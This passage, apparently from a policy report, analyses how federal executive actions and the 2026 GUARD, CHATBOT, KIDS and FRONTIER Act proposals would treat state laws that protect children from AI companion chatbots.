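The objectors did not want to rely on officials' restraint. The Center for American Progress pointed out that the drafters could easily have added a child-safety exception to the sections on lawsuits and funding, and that they took care to write their concern about censorship into the Commerce list. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* noted that Commerce must consult the White House's AI advisers about the list but need not consult anyone on child safety. *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children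 at Risk* (2025), from the child-safety nonprofit Fairplay, accepted that the order "says it exempts child safety laws" but doubted that the exemption would hold. Fairplay recalled that an earlier preemption proposal had come with a similar promise and would still have displaced state limits on addictive algorithms.

The objectors are right about the order's text. Pfefferkorn agrees with them about what Section 8(b) says but disagrees about what officials would do, so the administration's use of the order is the better test.

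### Has the order cost any state a chatbot law or federal money?

The Commerce list, the broadband notice and the FTC statement were due on March 11, 2026, but *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on April 24 that none had appeared. Without the list, the FCC had no deadline and Commerce had no named states to penalize.

On that same April day, the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit against a state AI law, though not one about children. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado on April 9 over a law against "algorithmic discrimination", which governs AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a mortgage. According to the Justice Department (2026), the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the law makes companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while exempting algorithms designed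 to increase diversity. Its announcement does not mention child safety or chatbots. The Colorado law was the only state law named in the executive order, but the department did not answer when asked whether the case was part of its work under the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Colorado law until the court could rule on xAI's planned request for an injunction. All sides had asked for the pause (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). In May the state replaced the law with a weaker one, which requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. The lawsuit may have made the legislature act sooner, but Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, attributes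 the weakening to Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had pressed for it.

The FTC published its proposed statement in July. It reasons that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers for ideological ends, so a state law that forces a company to do this conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The FTC (2026) again gave Colorado's law as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and also objected on free-speech grounds (EFF, 2026). Courts would have to settle the dispute, since a policy statement only sets out how the commission interprets the law.

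The proposal poses little danger to chatbot laws. A suicide protocol that a statute openly requires is neither secret nor ideological, and the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reads the proposal as allowing companies to block illegal content. Pfefferkorn's hard case is more at risk, because accurate information about suicide is not necessarily illegal.

About $21 billion in non-deployment funds is at stake, and in March the Commerce agency that runs BEAD postponed its guidance on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that states would keep the money, but Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* noted that nobody knew how his department would carry out the threat over AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD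 Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency issued a policy notice around the start of September, and that states were still waiting at the end of that month to learn how they could use all their funds. The delay affects every state, so it is not a penalty for passing a chatbot law.

So far, Pfefferkorn's prediction has held for laws already on the books. The administration is not known to have sued over a chatbot child-safety law or to have withheld money because of one. The clearest evidence is from June 2026, when Levy found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state under the order, and reported its assurance that it would not target laws protecting children. Levy also found no sign of court action, but overlooked the Colorado case. The order has not stopped states from using general law either. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October accuse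 it of harming children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Companies can still challenge chatbot laws without the order, for example on First Amendment grounds.

### The pressure on state bills

Bills have fared worse than enacted laws. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The letter gave no legal reason, and officials offered the sponsor no changes that would satisfy them, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). The bill died, and Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed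 the letter. It also reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers had complained to Trump about the pressure.

Florida mattered more to the parents. DeSantis had proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots, and Garcia and Furniss said they hoped every state would adopt one, according to Central Florida Public Media (2025). On February 23, The Daily Signal's *White House Takes Stand Against DeSantis AI Bill* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had contacted Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. The state Senate passed it in March and again, almost unanimously, in a special session in April, but Perez refused to hold a House vote either time.

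The White House's call may not have decided the matter. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a source close to the House leadership who said Perez already opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should lead on AI. But Perez himself pointed to Trump's wish to put the federal government in charge of AI regulation, so Trump's opposition to state AI laws gave him a public reason to block the bill, whether or not the call changed his mind.

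Two Republican senators in Missouri stalled a colleague's AI bill because they feared losing almost $90 million in BEAD broadband funds, though no one had yet carried out the threat to that money. The bill would have made the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for the harm those systems cause. Its sponsor, Joe Nicola, told the senators that Texas had passed AI protections and lost nothing. But by April he was on his 11th draft, trying to meet the White House's objections, as Mitchell reported in *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (2026).

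In Tennessee, by contrast, the White House asked Senator Ken Yager to cut several provisions from a bill on AI safety and chatbots, and he offered an amendment that kept the parts on child safety and transparent reporting. This suggests that the White House could tolerate a narrow child-safety bill and objected mainly to broader duties on AI developers. A sponsor who puts both in one bill, as Utah's did, risks losing the child-safety provisions along with the rest. Still, Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed their chatbot laws despite the White House's opposition to state AI laws.

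## Do the parents oppose any national standard?

No, the parents have repeatedly asked Congress for a federal law, but they object to any that would override stronger state laws. In November 2025, House members introduced their own version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). ParentsSOS, a coalition of 20 families harmed by social media and other online services, objected that this version would stop states from enforcing their own child-protection laws, and urged Congress to pass the Senate's KOSA instead (Fairplay, *Survivor Parents ‘Deeply Disappointed’ in House Version*, 2025).

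The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, took the same position in March 2026. Its *NPU Poll* (2026) called for federal age verification and parental controls over what AI can discuss with children, along with "full preservation of state laws that go further than any federal floor."

### The April letter and the GUARD Act

In late April 2026, Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss wrote to the senior Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees to ask for strict federal rules. Hundreds of other people signed the letter, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. The families endorsed the GUARD Act, Senator Josh Hawley's bill on companion chatbots, and contrasted it with proposals offering "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support."

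The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 that week, with the families present. Hawley told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against it until the last minute.

The committee also narrowed the bill's age checks. Hawley's original would have required them for every chatbot account. The committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), requires them only for "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users showed they were adults, and keep out everyone under 18. A 16-year-old could still use an ordinary homework helper, although Axios described the measure as a ban on chatbots interacting with minors.

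The Raines' case shows how hard it would be to distinguish companion chatbots from others. The definition of a companion can include a chatbot that responds to a user's "emotional disclosures", so ChatGPT might count as a homework helper for one teenager and a companion for another. OpenAI would then have to check many users' ages or prevent emotional conversations.

Other parts of the bill apply to all consumer chatbots, which would have to disclose that they are AI and could not pose as licensed professionals, as Garcia alleges one did with her son. Companies could face fines of up to $250,000 per offense for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that draws minors into sexual conversations or induces them to harm themselves. The federal attorney general would enforce the rules, and state attorneys general could seek injunctions. The bill doesn't give families a right to sue, so they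 would still depend on state law for compensation.

Section 7(e) preserves any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal act, so a state ban on companion chatbots for minors would remain in force. California's SB 243 is less clear because it lets minors use these chatbots with safeguards but also lets injured people sue. A company could obey both SB 243 and the federal act, so SB 243 would probably remain in force too, though Section 7(e) does not guarantee it.

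### The Cruz–Schatz alternative

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act on April 28, two days before the GUARD Act vote. It would let minors use chatbots under their parents' supervision. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary (2026), companies would need a parent's consent before a minor could open an account, and would have to offer "family accounts" that let parents monitor use. Teenagers' accounts not linked to a parent would stay on the most protective settings. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

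OpenAI's support probably made the families trust the bill less. Their letter did not name the bill, but it criticized proposals that put "most of the burdens on kids and parents."

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, makes the best argument for leaving the decision to parents. Its *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) points out that the GUARD Act has no exception for parental consent and treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old. Some teenagers use companions to practice social skills or get advice. ITIF also expects courts to object to the bill's restrictions on speech, and warns that accurate age checks would reduce adults' privacy. These are real drawbacks, but parental supervision works only when the parent knows about the account, understands the danger, and notices a crisis in time.

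Some of the parents' allies support the CHATBOT Act, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the AI-safety group Encode AI and David's Legacy Foundation. Maurine Molak, who took part in the December protest against preemption, founded the foundation with her family after her son David's death. These groups were more willing than the families to back a bill milder than Hawley's, though supporting it does not mean they oppose his.

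The CHATBOT Act seems to leave states more room than the industry wants. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for app developers, welcomed the bill in *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026) but wanted its preemption provision improved to avoid "adding to the patchwork of state laws." That suggests a state ban on companion chatbots for minors would survive the version introduced in April, though the provision's text would be stronger evidence than this complaint.

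### The case for one national standard

A chatbot company offers much the same service in every state. If one state requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to a machine, another requires them every three hours, and a third bars minors altogether, the company can work out where each user lives and build different versions, which is hardest for small firms with few lawyers. Or it can apply the strictest rule everywhere, which lets one state's legislature set policy for people in other states who cannot vote it out.

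The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects to Section 7(e) in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* because it wants a federal chatbot standard to replace inconsistent state rules, giving parents, children and companies one rule to follow. State-by-state regulation also leaves gaps. Children in states without a chatbot law need protection as much as children in California, and Eichen and Leong counted 39 states that had not passed one by June 2026.

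Supporters of a national standard also point to China. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) notes that legislators in 27 states introduced hundreds of online child-safety bills in the first half of 2026, and that many members of Congress fear a patchwork of AI laws will slow American companies. This worry is more persuasive for rules on how companies build advanced models than for a ban on companion chatbots for minors, which limits who may use one kind of product and would probably do little to slow AI research.

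The Daily Signal argues that Congress must justify a single standard. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank that supports the CHATBOT Act, thinks Congress must provide broader protection if it wants broader preemption. A strong federal law could be worthwhile for families in the 39 states, even if it took some powers away from a few states.

The parents reply that Congress has promised such protection for years without passing it, as with KOSA. Representative Jennifer McClellan of Virginia, who supported the House's 2026 bill, said in the debate that "we are probably 20 years too late," according to the Congressional Record.

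A bill that both protected children and preempted state laws would partly answer the parents' objection. But Congress might take years to update its rules, and if those rules were a ceiling, states could not pass stronger ones in the meantime. The gaps between states also support a federal minimum rather than a ceiling, because a minimum would protect children everywhere. A ceiling would add uniformity, but its supporters have to show that uniformity is worth losing the stronger state laws.

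### How the KIDS Act changed

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, H.R. 7757, shows how much the wording of a preemption clause matters. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie, approved it on a party-line vote in March 2026. The committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), combined rules for social media, games and chatbots. Chatbot companies would have to tell minors they were talking to AI, show crisis-line information when a minor raised suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. These duties would apply only if the company knew the user was under 17 or willfully disregarded that fact.

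Section 407 of that text would have voided any state law that "conflicts with this title", but it spared tort law, product liability law, criminal penalties and general consumer law. A state ban on minors would not conflict with a federal disclosure rule in the simplest sense, because a company can obey both. But courts also strike down state laws that obstruct Congress's purposes, and a company could argue that Congress had chosen to let minors use chatbots with warnings. A state ban might have survived, particularly if the state enforced it with criminal penalties, but only after a lawsuit.

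The Tech Oversight Project's *Letter from 500 Parents* (2026) asked Congress to reject the bill. Its signers included Garcia and the mothers of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13, and Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. In a separate letter published by The Tech Oversight Project (2026), ParentsTogether Action, Encode AI, the Social Media Victims Law Center and others complained that lawmakers had removed or disclaimed every provision the signers had fought for.

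On May 26, 44 state attorneys general (2026) also objected to the bill's "sweeping federal preemption." As in November, the attorneys general of Florida and Texas did not sign. But the signers wrote that many attorneys general strongly supported a federal bill, the Senate's KOSA, which keeps state authority intact and would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to children. They argued that it was "too soon" to stop states from experimenting, because state law can adapt to new technology faster than federal law can.

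In June, Guthrie reached a compromise with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. Whitford (2026) judged in *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’* that Republicans had made substantive concessions. The new Section 704 preempts state laws only where they conflict with the act, and lets states pass and enforce laws giving "greater protection to minors." The chatbot rules now also apply when a company "should have known" a user was a minor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), which describes the bill as a "federal floor."

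This version of the bill would almost certainly leave in force a state ban on companion chatbots for minors. The bill generally defines a minor as someone under 17, so a ban covering 17-year-olds would protect people the bill does not count as minors, but it would not obviously conflict with any of the federal rules.

Pallone told the House that the bill was "a floor, not a ceiling" and that families' lawsuits against chatbot companies should be able to continue. The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29, with 11 votes more than the two-thirds required under the fast-track procedure its leaders had chosen.

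### The parents divide over the compromise

Ten ParentsSOS members from seven families welcomed the June text, including its protection for stronger state laws. In Fairplay's *KIDS Act Statement* (2026), they called the agreement "an important step" but still asked for a duty of care. Two of the signers, Molak and Deb Schmill, watched from the House gallery as Guthrie credited them during the debate with helping to shape the bill. Fairplay (2026) called the bill's passage valuable but insufficient.

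Other groups still wanted the House to vote no. *Falsely-Named KIDS Act Places Big Tech Above Children and Their Families*, from the political reform group Issue One, reported that more than 90 other child-safety organizations opposed the bill. Issue One objected that the bill left out the duty of care and protections related to suicide, depression and addiction, and warned that it could set a bad precedent for AI legislation. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation had attacked the earlier text's limits on states in its *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026). It also hosted a briefing against the revised bill on the day of the vote, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

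Garcia signed the March letter before the preemption clause changed, so her signature does not put her in this second group. By late June, the bill's critics mainly disagreed about whether the federal minimum was strong enough to be worth passing.

Some senators still attacked the bill over preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell said its language would have blocked landmark social media cases in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Section 704 suggests otherwise, because it expressly preserves tort and product liability law. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted a federal law with no preemption at all. In their *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), he and Marsha Blackburn faulted the House for not passing "a federal standard that will protect America's children."

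### The White House framework and the FRONTIER Act

The White House published its framework for a national AI law on March 20, 2026. Section 8(b) of the executive order had barred the framework's drafters from proposing to preempt child-safety laws. But if Congress wrote that exception to cover only generally applicable laws, the kind White House adviser David Sacks had mentioned in December, a state ban on companion chatbots could still be preempted because it applies specifically to AI.

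Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, negotiated the other proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, which could have suspended any state chatbot ban that fell within its scope and outside its exceptions. In November they proposed floor preemption instead, which would leave a stronger state ban in effect. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do little for children in states without a chatbot law.

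| Proposal | Treatment of state law | Would a state ban on companion chatbots for minors survive? |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, committee version | Protects laws at least as protective | Yes |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Leaves more state rules than industry wants | Probably |
| KIDS Act, March committee version | Voids conflicting laws, with exceptions for general law | Uncertain |
| KIDS Act, as passed by the House | Floor | Almost certainly |
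| White House framework, March | National law displacing some state AI laws | Depends on the child-safety exception |
| FRONTIER Act, June draft | Three-year preemption | Depends on scope and exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act, November proposal | Floor | Yes |

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Blumenthal called the KIDS Act "dead in the Senate", while Cruz said he was open to negotiation, according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*. On August 5, Cruz's Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate version of KOSA (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). KOSA was one of four child-safety proposals the committee advanced that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The CHATBOT Act, which also passed unanimously, was probably another. The full Senate is not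 known to have voted on any of these bills, or on the GUARD Act, by early December.

Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and Democrats will then take over the House majority. Pallone is the most likely successor to Guthrie as committee chair, which makes another House bill with a ceiling on state child-safety laws less likely. Supporters of broad preemption therefore have reason to seek a deal before January. Zweifel-Keegan suggested in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that the White House might already have backed that bill in exchange for later support for preempting state AI laws.
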